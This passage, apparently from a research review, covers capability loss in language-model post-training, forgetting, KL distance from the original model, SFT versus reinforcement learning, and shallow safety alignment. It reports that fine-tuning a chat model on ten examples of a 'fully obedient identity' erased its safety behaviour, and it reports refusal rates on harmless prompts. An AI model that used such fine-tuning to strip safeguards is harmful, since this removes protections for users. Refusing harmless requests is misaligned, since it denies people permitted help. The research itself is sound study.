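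Training for reasoning from a base model gave a similar pattern with larger gains. QwQ-32B lost 5.4% and gained 10.3%. Harmon and colleagues saw no clear difference here between SFT and reinforcement learning. Further training of models that were already instruction-tuned had little effect with a small dataset and mixed effects with a large one. Overall, they found much less forgetting than earlier continual-learning studies had suggested. Unlike Lin and colleagues, they found that averaging weights did not reliably reduce forgetting, possibly because the models they averaged were further apart.

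The instruction-tuned models had been through both SFT and preference tuning, so these figures do not show the effect of preference tuning alone. Harmon and colleagues also think many of the gains come from models using what they already knew in response to simpler prompts. Likewise, some of the losses may occur on questions where the models still have the relevant knowledge.

### Format, refusals and intended changes

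Answer format alone can produce a large apparent loss. One task in Yuan's experiment with company filings was to extract a company's ticker symbol, a section number and a date from a passage. Partway through DPO, a scorer that required an exact match measured 61.6% accuracy. Most of the supposed errors were answers such as "1" where the key had "Item 1". A scorer that treated the two as equal measured 98.8%. Yuan had set this rule before the main runs, which matters because a rule written afterwards could count real errors as correct.

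The same scorer showed that most of the 30-point fall in accuracy at sorting questions into categories came from wrong choices, and only part from format. Before DPO, accuracy was 93.75%, so at most 6.25% of the answers had a wrong label. At the end of training, 25.8% had a permitted label that was wrong, and another 10.6% did not start with one of the five permitted labels.

The prompt can affect a benchmark score as much as the scorer does. Harmon and colleagues gave base models a few solved examples to teach them the answer format. When they instead used a bare chat prompt to test models trained further on code, those models appeared to have forgotten a great deal. This was mainly because the models surrounded their answers with code, which made the answers hard to extract.

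A refusal usually counts as a wrong answer on a benchmark, and preference tuning can make refusals more or less common. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), DPO after SFT seems to have raised a Llama model's refusals of harmless prompts from 22% to about 31% and lowered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's from about 19% to 14%. Refusals of harmful prompts also rose for the Llama model and fell for the Qwen model, by about three points each. This looks more like a change in general willingness to answer than a better ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Such a change could lower the Llama model's score on a knowledge test and raise the Qwen model's, even if neither had learned or forgotten any facts.

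Preference tuning makes some changes that developers want. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes a preference stage that lengthened the 70-billion-parameter model's replies from 253 to 495 tokens. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, rose from 25.9 to 59.4, and its scores for following explicit instructions changed by no more than a point. A word-overlap score such as F1 could still have fallen because the replies were longer. Asking the model for one-line answers would show whether it can still give them.

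Comparisons with a base model are especially difficult. Harmon and colleagues left the truthfulness test TruthfulQA out of these comparisons. The test is meant to measure default behaviour, and the solved examples that a base model needs would change that behaviour.

### Abilities that return

Even a wrong answer in the right format may not mean that the knowledge is gone. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024), Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan argued that fine-tuning skews a model's inference about which task it faces, rather than erasing the ability. If so, a different prompt could bring the ability back.

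Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) designed a stricter test in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a model from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

To test whether the model had lost the facts, they took copies of it from different points in training, retrained each on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The halves did not overlap, so retraining could restore the model's ability to answer such questions but could not teach it the answers being tested. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and to 96% for the final copy. The recovery may be larger than these figures suggest, because the 10% figure was scored on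 only the first token of each answer, while the 96% figure required the whole answer to be right.

Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", meaning the ability to apply knowledge to a task, not agreement with human preferences. Accuracy on the old questions was 11% after ordinary training and at most 22% with several standard remedies that do not use stored data, including regularization and model merging. Freezing the layers nearest the input raised it to 44%.

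They found a similar pattern in safety training. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity reduced its safety score from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten refusals written by the original model brought the score back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence than the biography experiment, because ten refusals might be enough to teach a capable model to refuse from scratch.

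#### Lost access and slow erosion

In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (October 2026) explained how a model can lose access to many facts at once and then regain it. They trained a small model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, whose answers came from separate lists, so no one in A shared a home town with anyone in B, for example. They then trained it only on new people whose answers came from B's list. Recall of A collapsed, then partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, even though A never reappeared in the training data. After that, it slowly declined. When the new answers came from both lists, recall of A declined slowly without first collapsing.

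A simplified model explains the collapse. It represents the subject of each fact i by a vector, called a key:

k_i = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e_i,

where μ is common to all the facts, e_i belongs to fact i alone, and α sets how much the keys share. Any two keys overlap by about α, so training on new facts also moves the internal representation h of every old fact, at a rate of roughly

−α · (average gradient of the loss on the new facts).

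This pushes all the old facts in the same direction, towards the new answers. The answers in A become inaccessible, but the differences between the old facts barely change. Later, the shared shift starts to make the new facts harder to tell apart, because the network rescales its internal states to a fixed size and a large shared part leaves little room for what is specific to each fact. Further training therefore reduces the shift. Meanwhile, small changes to individual facts accumulate and do lasting damage.

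Palit and colleagues checked this by subtracting the average change in the old facts' output scores. The collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They also tested OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, on real facts it could already recall. After training it on new facts, they removed the largest direction from the change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also reduced recall of the new facts, but when the edited and unedited models were equally accurate on new facts, the edited model recalled more of the old ones.

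Without the edit, access returned when the new facts were arbitrary, but not when they were about real products, whose names give clues about the maker. The shared shift kept helping the model predict the maker, so training never reversed it.

Neither study used preference tuning, and both concern recall of facts, not skills such as translation. Preference tuning pushes many replies towards a common style, so a shared shift is plausible there too. Even if the alignment tax consists mostly of lost access, the model is still less useful to people who don't know how to restore that access. But restoring it could take much less work than teaching the model everything again.

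### Changes that a benchmark misses

A lower score may not mean that a model has lost knowledge. A model's behaviour may also change without affecting its score, for two reasons given in *Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025). A benchmark covers only some of the inputs a model could receive, and it reduces the model's behaviour to a score, which discards information.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a two-option question with probability 0.95, and training lowers this to 0.55. If the scorer takes the more likely answer, the score stays the same, although the new model's KL divergence from the old one is 0.69 nats. A further drop to 0.45 makes the answer wrong, although this model's KL divergence from the 0.55 model is only 0.02 nats.

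Yuan's results show such a gap between probabilities and scores. DPO lowered the log-probability of correct answers by 1.04 nats per token for structured tool calls and by 1.47 for category labels, yet accuracy fell more than eight times as much on category labels. The two tasks differed more in log-probability with the compressed weights that Yuan used to measure accuracy, where the falls were 0.22 and 1.59 nats from an early point in training. Even so, the change in probability does not directly show how much accuracy was lost.

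Sanati and colleagues therefore define forgetting by a model's predictions. Imagine training a model on k samples of its own output. These contain nothing new to it, so its predictions should stay the same on average. If q stands for its predictions before this training and q*_k for its average predictions afterwards, its propensity to forget is

Γ_k = D(q ‖ q*_k),

where D is a measure of divergence such as KL. This does not depend on whether the answers are correct, and it does not count a change of mind that new evidence justifies. A learner that updates its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule has a Γ_k of zero, even though its parameters change with each observation. The experiments used small networks, and an estimate for a language model would still have to rely on a limited set of prompts. The definition is most useful as a reminder that changed weights, changed behaviour and lost information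 are different things.

### The choice of baseline

The size of the tax, and even its sign, can depend on which earlier model is used as the baseline. In the InstructGPT results, the PPO model's HellaSwag score was 3.2 points below GPT-3's, which would count as a tax, but 1.8 points above the SFT model's, which would count as a gain.

The baseline can also change how large a gain looks. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that a model scored 66.8 on MMLU-Redux, a knowledge test, before SFT, 73.2 after it and 75.5 after a later stage called APO. The final score is 8.7 points higher than the score before SFT, but only 2.3 points higher than the score after it.

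An alignment tax measured against the SFT model leaves out any damage that SFT has already done. SFT on texts of up to 16,384 tokens reduced the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model's score for finding information in texts of 262,144 tokens from 54.8 to 8.3. Its scores on short texts held up. Its developers repaired the damage with another round of SFT on long texts. If they had repaired it in a later stage instead, that stage could have shown a large gain over the SFT model.

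"The SFT model" can be ambiguous too. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), SFT for the Instruct version of Olmo 3, an open model family, starts from a model that has already had SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples, rather than from the base model.

The natural baseline for measuring capability loss from preference tuning is the checkpoint immediately before it. For a finished assistant's total loss since pretraining, the baseline is the base model, with a prompt that brings out what that model can do. Even the effect of a single stage depends on the stages before it. On the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, DPO with newly sampled responses raised the IFEval score by 5.9 points when it directly followed SFT, but by only 3.8 when reinforcement learning came in between.

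### What a tax figure should state

To be interpretable, a reported tax should include:

- the exact checkpoint used as the baseline, and the prompts given to both models;
- the numbers of answers lost and gained, the number of questions and the starting accuracy;
- the scoring rule, with format errors and refusals counted separately;
- the changes in behaviour that developers intended;
- the size of the loss that the data can rule out;
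- any attempt to recover the lost answers, and its result.

A model's starting accuracy limits what counts of lost and gained answers can show. Yuan's model got 98.75% of tool calls right before DPO, so it had almost no room to improve. Over eight runs, it lost 45 correct answers and gained none.

"No significant difference" may only mean that the test had too few questions, so it is important to state what the data can rule out. Yuan set a limit of five points before the main runs and required the 90% confidence intervals for the change to lie entirely within it. Tool calls did not meet this requirement because one interval extended to a loss of 5.3 points, although their average loss was within the limit.

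Yuan's result for extracting facts comes close to meeting the whole list. Accuracy fell from 97.5% at the SFT checkpoint to 96.95% over eight runs of 160 questions, with 22 answers lost and 15 gained. The wider of the two confidence intervals for the change ran from −2.07 to +0.98 points. Yuan documented the 30-point loss on the sorting task just as carefully, but did not test whether a different prompt or brief retraining would restore the lost answers, so that loss could reflect erased knowledge, lost access to it, or both.

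## Whether distance from the original model determines forgetting

Two training runs can teach a model the same skill but cause it to lose very different amounts of earlier ability. One possible reason is that a model forgets more the further training moves its responses from the original model's. Another is that a model may forget less when it learns from its own responses than from responses it didn't generate. The two are hard to separate because training a model on its own responses (on-policy training) also tends to keep it close to the original model.

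### The forgetting law

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning in *RL's Razor* and argued that distance from the original model determines forgetting. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and calls to software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. For reinforcement learning on the language tasks, they used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of answers to each prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, and there was no KL penalty. For SFT, the model imitated correct solutions from elsewhere, such as DeepSeek R1's solutions to the mathematics problems.

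They trained dozens of models each with reinforcement learning and SFT, varying the settings, and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning a new skill and keeping earlier abilities. With reinforcement learning, scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed as the new skill improved. With SFT, the same improvement came with a considerable loss of earlier ability, most of all in mathematics.

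To look for the cause, they needed an experiment small enough to run hundreds of times. They taught a small network to recognise clothing in pictures and to respond to a picture of a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 all count as correct. They then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Many different networks can do the digit task perfectly, just as many different texts can solve a mathematics problem.

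A made-up example shows how far apart these networks can be. Suppose the original network, when shown an even digit, gives each even label a probability of 0.16 and each odd label 0.04. Suppose also that three networks trained further from it all reach 99.5% accuracy, and that each gives a probability of 0.001 to every label absent from its training data.

| Labels used for even digits | KL(π₀ ‖ π), in nats | KL(π ‖ π₀), in nats |
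|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 3.69 | 1.77 |
| 0 or 4, equally often | 2.81 | 1.09 |
| All five even digits, equally often | 0.56 | 0.20 |

Here π₀ is the original network and π is the new one. The first two rows correspond to SFT datasets that Shenfeld and colleagues used. The last row is what they call the oracle, the labels that reach full accuracy with the smallest change. To find it, one removes the wrong labels and keeps the right ones in their original proportions.

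A quadratic function of KL(π₀ ‖ π), measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), and the runs with SFT and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve. SFT on the oracle labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on data from a network already trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. In this small problem, then, forgetting depended on which answers the network learned to give, and the training algorithm mattered only through its effect on those answers.

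For the language models the fit was looser, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the extra scatter to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

This KL, KL(π₀ ‖ π), averages over the original model's responses, so it is large when the new model no longer gives answers that the original often gave. The penalty in preference tuning is the reverse, KL(π ‖ π₀), which averages over the new model's responses and is large when the new model gives answers that the original rarely gave. The direction made little difference in the digit problem, where KL(π ‖ π₀) predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.93. Distances between weights predicted it much less well, with an R² of 0.34 for the L1 distance and 0.58 for a distance weighted by Fisher information, which EWC also uses.

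### Why reinforcement learning stays close

When every answer is either right or wrong, there is a single closest perfect model. Let S be the set of right answers to a prompt and π₀(S) the original model's chance of giving one. For any model q that is always right,

KL(q ‖ π₀) = KL(q ‖ π₀ restricted to S) − log π₀(S).

Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q is the original model with its wrong answers removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up to sum to one. The smallest possible distance is therefore −log π₀(S), or about 1.39 nats if the original model was right a quarter of the time. The standard solution for preference tuning, which reweights responses by exp(r/β), converges to this same model as β approaches zero.

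Shenfeld and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions reinforcement learning finds this closest model without any penalty. Each update reweights responses that the model already gives, so nothing drives a change in the proportions among right answers. Real networks do not meet all of these conditions, and the proof concerns KL(π ‖ π₀), while the forgetting law uses KL(π₀ ‖ π).

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in two ways that could explain the result. The model learns from its own responses, and it learns from wrong answers, which training makes less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task to separate the effects of these differences.

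| | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own responses | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Responses from elsewhere | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce trains the model only on its own correct answers. SimPO is a variant of DPO that uses no reference model, and here it was trained on correct solutions paired with another model's mistakes. Both on-policy methods kept the model closer to its original state and preserved more of its earlier abilities than the two off-policy methods did, while learning from wrong answers made little difference.

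Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown), then tested it on the other tasks, on mathematics and on two safety benchmarks. When Llama-3.1-8B learned MMLU questions by SFT on a larger model's answers, it gained 11.1 points on MMLU and lost an average of 38.5 points on the other tests. With GRPO it gained 14.6 points and lost nothing. Removing GRPO's KL penalty noticeably changed the trade-off between gains and losses only for the Llama models on IFEval.

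One of their baselines, "Self-SFT", fits the theory less well. The original model answers each prompt five times and is then trained on its own correct answers. These are exactly what the closest perfect model would write, so the training target is ideal. Yet Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points of earlier ability after Self-SFT on MMLU, compared with 0.3 after GRPO. It also moved much further from the original model, with a KL of 39.3 against 4.1.

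This is probably because five samples represent a distribution poorly. A model that trains on them repeatedly, with large updates, learns those particular texts and becomes less likely to produce the many other answers it could have given. Chen and colleagues found that drawing fresh samples at the start of each pass through the prompts prevented most of the forgetting, even though the samples were slightly out of date by the end of the pass.

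### Old and new modes

Chen and colleagues also ask why on-policy training should reduce forgetting, because a textbook argument suggests the opposite. If π* is the ideal model, SFT minimises KL(π* ‖ π), which is high when π gives very low probability to responses that π* would write. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises KL(π ‖ π*), which can stay fairly low even if π concentrates on one kind of good response and ignores the others. By this argument, reinforcement learning should lose old behaviour more readily than SFT.

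They tested this with bell curves on a line. The target had two peaks, or modes, an old one at −3 with three quarters of the probability and a new one at 3.5. When the model was a single bell curve that started on the old mode, the textbook argument held, because the curve had to move away from the old mode to reach the new one. By the time its overlap with the new mode had risen by 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, its overlap with the old mode had fallen by 0.64 with SFT and 0.70 with reinforcement learning.

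The order reversed when the model had two curves, one on the old mode and one free to move. SFT lost 0.12 of the old overlap, while reinforcement learning moved the free curve to the new mode and barely changed the other. The case with several modes is probably more realistic, because a pretrained language model can respond in many different ways. But reinforcement learning also began to forget when the new mode was further from the free curve.

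Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, worked out the mathematics. Let β now stand for the share of probability that the model gives to the old mode. If the two modes do not overlap and SFT uses only new data, its loss is

log(1/(1 − β)) + a term that does not depend on β.

The first part is 1.39 at β = 0.75, 0.69 at β = 0.5 and zero at β = 0. SFT therefore keeps draining the old mode even when both curves already have the right shape. For reinforcement learning the corresponding part is

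β log(β/α) + (1 − β) log((1 − β)/(1 − α)),

where α is the old mode's share of the target. This is smallest at β = α, so the old mode keeps its share.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to SFT, because the target for reinforcement learning includes the old behaviour and the SFT data does not. Adding data from the old mode to the SFT data is replay, and if that data makes up a fraction λ of the total, the best β is λ. But the mixture argument cannot explain why most of Chen and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty forgot just as little, since those runs had no term favouring the old behaviour.

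It also treats old and new behaviour as competing for the same probability mass, whereas a language model has a separate distribution for every prompt, so training on new prompts can damage behaviour on old ones only through shared weights. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes one way this could happen, in a very simple classifier that outputs one token. Demonstrations have a style as well as a meaning, and fitting the style can shift the boundary between meanings that the classifier relied on for older tasks, even if every demonstration is correct. It is unknown whether large networks forget for the same reason, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not have an explanation for why a large shift on the new task harms old ones.

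### Supervised fine-tuning with smaller steps

In November 2026, Joshi, Srebro and Malach challenged the idea that on-policy training is what prevents forgetting in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They changed two ordinary SFT settings, the learning rate (which sets the size of each update) and the batch size (the number of examples used for each update).

In one experiment, training Qwen2.5-7B on a tool-use task with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 64 raised its score on that task from 41.24% to 67.35%, but lowered its average on six earlier abilities from 64.97% to 54.26%. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 16, the model scored 1.03 points lower on tool use, a difference of one question on the 97-question test, and its average on the earlier abilities was 9.27 points higher. Most of the first model's loss was in instruction following, where it scored 40.05%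 and the second model scored 69.86%.

Joshi and colleagues then repeated four of the comparisons between SFT and GRPO from *Retaining by Doing*. Each cell gives the change on the new task, then the average change on five other tasks, in percentage points.

| Model and new task | SFT, large steps | SFT, small steps | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
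| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

Smaller steps removed most of the forgetting in all four cases. SFT became roughly as good as GRPO on the 8B model, but GRPO still forgot less on the 1B model. The "large steps" column uses learning rates from the training script that Chen and colleagues released. For the 8B model, that rate is ten times the one in their paper's appendix, but it reproduces the heavy forgetting they reported.

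Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate for Self-SFT and found that the model forgot less but learned the new task less well. Batch size may account for some of the difference. In the first row of the table, Joshi and colleagues cut the batch size from 128 examples to 16 along with the learning rate, so the model took eight times as many steps over the same data.

A learning-rate sweep by Cho and colleagues points to the same conclusion. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B at five learning rates on 1,024 examples of C-STANCE, the three-way classification task from their replay experiments. The last column gives retention on four other tasks.

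| Learning rate | Change on C-STANCE | Change on the worst-affected old task | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | +12.0 | −0.5 | 97.0% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁷ | +3.3 | −2.2 | 94.7% |
| 10⁻⁶ | +10.5 | −9.6 | 89.6% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | +9.7 | −19.6 | 82.2% |
| 10⁻⁵ | −2.1 | −63.2 | 32.9% |

As the learning rate rose from 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁶, the gain on the new task fell slightly while forgetting grew sixfold. At 10⁻⁵, performance fell on both the new task and the old ones. Each rate had only two runs, and the small gain at 3 × 10⁻⁷ has a standard error of 5.1 points, so that row is weak evidence about learning. A rate of 10⁻⁵ is not too high in general, since Qwen3-4B learned the same task well at that rate in the replay experiments.

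On-policy training keeps an advantage when the new task is harder to learn. Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). In SDFT, the model writes an answer, and a slowly updated copy of the model that can also see a demonstration supplies the target probabilities for each token. With settings chosen for both learning and retention, the two methods were close on chemistry and tool use. On questions from the US bar exam, SFT gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9, while SDFT gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. With the loss capped at 3 points, SFT gained only 7.3 points and SDFT gained 18.5. SDFT also worked across a wider range of learning rates, although it caused severe forgetting at the highest ones.

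Part of the dispute is still open. Shenfeld and colleagues searched settings that included learning rates down to 10⁻⁵ and batches of 16, kept only the best trade-offs, and still found heavy forgetting with SFT on chemistry in models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Joshi and colleagues trained the 7B model on the same kind of chemistry questions, at settings within that range, and it lost 1.4 points across nine abilities. They also had trouble reproducing the amount of forgetting reported in a later paper from Shenfeld's group, and do not know why.

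Forgetting may depend partly on the demonstrations. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained two models on solutions from Qwen3-32B and found much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base, which comes from the same family as the teacher. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test outside the training task, the Qwen model even beat the models trained by reinforcement learning.

### How far distance predicts forgetting

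These results refute the claim that a model must train on its own responses to avoid forgetting, but not the claim about distance, which they may even support. A run with smaller steps probably ends closer to the original model, in which case the forgetting law would predict what Joshi and colleagues saw. But they did not measure KL. They did track how far the weights moved, and found that it gave no early warning of forgetting. That agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that weight distance is a poor predictor.

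The more serious evidence against the law comes from Chen and colleagues, who measured KL(π₀ ‖ π) for their two smallest models. For each model and task, GRPO had the smallest KL and the least forgetting. Across all runs, however, the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52, so a straight line would account for about 27% of the variation. The results for Qwen-2.5-1.5B show that the relationship can fail badly between tasks.

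| New task and method | KL from the original model | Earlier ability lost, in points |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, GRPO | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| MMLU, Self-SFT | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| MMLU, SFT | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| Countdown, GRPO | 34.9 | 0.9 |
| Countdown, Self-SFT | 896.1 | 19.5 |
| Countdown, SFT | 846.6 | 29.5 |

Training with GRPO on Countdown moved the model more than ten times as far from the original, measured by KL, as Self-SFT on MMLU did, but caused almost no forgetting. Some of the difference in KL may come from response length, because KL is summed over the tokens in a response and a long chain of arithmetic has many. But even on a single task, the method with the larger KL did not always cause more forgetting.

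KL measured on the old tasks' prompts limits how much the model can forget. According to *TMS* (2026), if scores run from 0 to 1, the average score on a set of prompts can change by at most the average of √(2 · KL) over those prompts. A KL of 0.02 nats on every prompt therefore limits the change to 0.2, and the inequality used in the proof would allow a limit half as large. The forgetting law has no such guarantee because it measures KL on the new task's prompts. It predicts forgetting only to the extent that changes on the new prompts accompany changes on the old ones, which depends on how much the tasks have in common.

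The guarantee that a small KL prevents a large loss also does not mean that a large KL causes one, since a model can reword all its answers and still get them right. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report what may be such a case. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions by SFT, then continued with reinforcement learning. On the old tasks, the final model was further from the original in KL than the SFT model was, yet it had kept more of the old abilities. It had also kept about 68% of the attention heads (small components that pass information between tokens) that the original model used for chemistry questions, compared with 52% for the SFT model. The experiment covers one model and one task, and it compares SFT with SFT plus further training, because the reinforcement learning started from the SFT model.

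If distance from the original model causes forgetting, penalising that distance should reduce it, but the results are mixed. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), fine-tuning on invented news articles reduced the mathematics score of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 37.2% to 23.9%. With a KL penalty, the score was 36.2%, though the model also learned less of the news. The 7-billion-parameter version fell from 49.9% to 24.5%, and its score was only 3 points higher with the same penalty. The penalty may have been too weak to keep the larger model close to the original, so this result does not settle whether distance causes forgetting.

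Distance is thus a reasonable guide for comparing runs that start from the same model and teach the same task, but a poor one for comparing different tasks. No one has shown that a given KL leads to a given loss of ability.

### From checkable answers to preferences

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers. On these tasks, if every answer in a group is right, all of them score exactly the group's average and GRPO makes no further change. In preference tuning, a reward model almost always scores one response a little higher than another, so training can keep moving the model away from the original for as long as it runs.

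Older results show that on-policy training does not prevent the tax in that setting. InstructGPT lost reading ability under PPO, which is on-policy, despite the KL penalty. Lin and colleagues' model lost most of its translation ability even though it trained on its own fresh responses in every round, a procedure much like the one that prevented most forgetting for Chen and colleagues. Off-policy DPO, meanwhile, left the benchmark averages of Lu and colleagues' three models intact. On-policy training often helps preserve old abilities, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

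Preference tuning may also have to move the model further. The closest model that always behaves as wanted is at a distance of −log π₀(S), where π₀(S) is the probability that the original model behaves that way, so rarer behaviour requires a larger move. If the original model refuses a harmful request 1% of the time, any model that always refuses it is at least 4.6 nats away. That change would be in responses to harmful prompts, and the law does not predict how much it would harm performance in mathematics.

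*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. They trained two reasoning models, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Qwen3-8B, to be safer. For SFT they used three datasets of safe reasoning, STAR-1, SafeChain and R2D-R1. They also tried contrastive pivot optimization (CPO), which learns from pairs of safe and unsafe reasoning. For reinforcement learning they used the STAR-1 prompts, a reward model to score the responses, and a KL penalty. In the table, safety is the AIR-Bench score, where higher means more refusals of risky requests, and reasoning is the average score on four tests of mathematics and science.

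| Training | DeepSeek 7B: safety | DeepSeek 7B: reasoning | Qwen3-8B: safety | Qwen3-8B: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 54.5 | 0.40 | 67.7 |
| SFT, STAR-1 | 0.59 | 54.5 | 0.51 | 68.1 |
| SFT, SafeChain | 0.25 | 52.7 | 0.29 | 64.7 |
| SFT, R2D-R1 | 0.41 | 50.6 | 0.43 | 59.9 |
| CPO, R2D-R1 | 0.41 | 52.0 | 0.55 | 64.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, STAR-1 prompts | 0.66 | 55.9 | 0.58 | 68.5 |

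Reinforcement learning gave the safest models and the best average reasoning. SFT on STAR-1 did no damage to reasoning on average either, though Jia and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning avoids the damage SFT does. The choice of dataset changed reasoning by up to 8 points, while reinforcement learning and SFT on STAR-1 differed by 1.4 points on one model and 0.4 on the other. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-8B lost about a point with reinforcement learning and held steady with SFT. Reinforcement learning had a clearer advantage in safety, where it had the help of a reward model that SFT lacked.

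The experiment cannot show that distance explains any of this because Jia and colleagues did not report KL. The penalty also makes it impossible to attribute the results to on-policy sampling alone. They ran SFT with one recommended learning rate, a practice that Joshi and colleagues warn about. Joshi and colleagues list DPO and other preference methods as cases still to be examined.

How a model learned its earlier behaviour may matter as much as how far it later moves. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trained Mistral and Qwen models for safety with different values of a robustness setting, then fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions. As their KL divergence grew, the models trained with one of these values kept more of their safety reward than others that had moved equally far.

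## The view that preserving the old model keeps alignment shallow

Penalties, replay, weight averaging and small learning rates all protect old abilities by limiting how much the model changes. A model trained under such limits could meet its alignment target by changing only the first few words of its replies. Low forgetting would then be a sign of shallow change. Some earlier results fit this view. LoRA sometimes forgets less because it learns less, and averaging a small share of base weights into Gemma-3-12B removed most of its gain on ToxiGen.

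### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) popularized the idea that alignment adds little to a pretrained model in *LIMA*. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which says that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that alignment mainly shows it what style and format to use in conversation. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference tuning. Human judges rated its replies as at least equal to GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and at least equal to those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%.

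Only 13 of the examples showed the model how to refuse a request. It still responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when that intent was implicit. The model had learned how to refuse from a few examples but could not reliably tell which requests to refuse.

For more direct evidence, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, took replies from Llama-2-7B's chat version and checked how the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. The base model ranked the chat model's token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The models differed mostly in stylistic words and the wording of refusals and disclaimers, and the differences shrank as the reply went on.

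These percentages can make the change look smaller than it is. In a reply of 200 tokens, the base model would have ranked a different token first at about 45 positions, and any of those tokens could have changed the rest of the reply. The base model also had the chat model's preceding text at every step, so the result shows that it can continue a good reply, which is easier than starting one.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such studies show how far superficial methods can go but don't measure how much of alignment is superficial. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) make the hypothesis more precise by defining a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score. The hypothesis is then that access to a pretrained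 model makes this length small for many hard tasks. In their experiments on mathematics, translation and instruction following, programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks.

A change can be deep even if it takes little information to describe. "Stop helping as soon as the request turns out to be harmful" is a short rule, but a model that followed it would behave differently at every point in a harmful reply. The hypothesis is about how much alignment adds, so it does not determine where in a reply the change takes effect.

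### Where aligned models differ from their base models

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) measured this for two families of open models, using 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies, and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. The team then started the unaligned base models' replies with a refusal phrase and let the models continue. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies.

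| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

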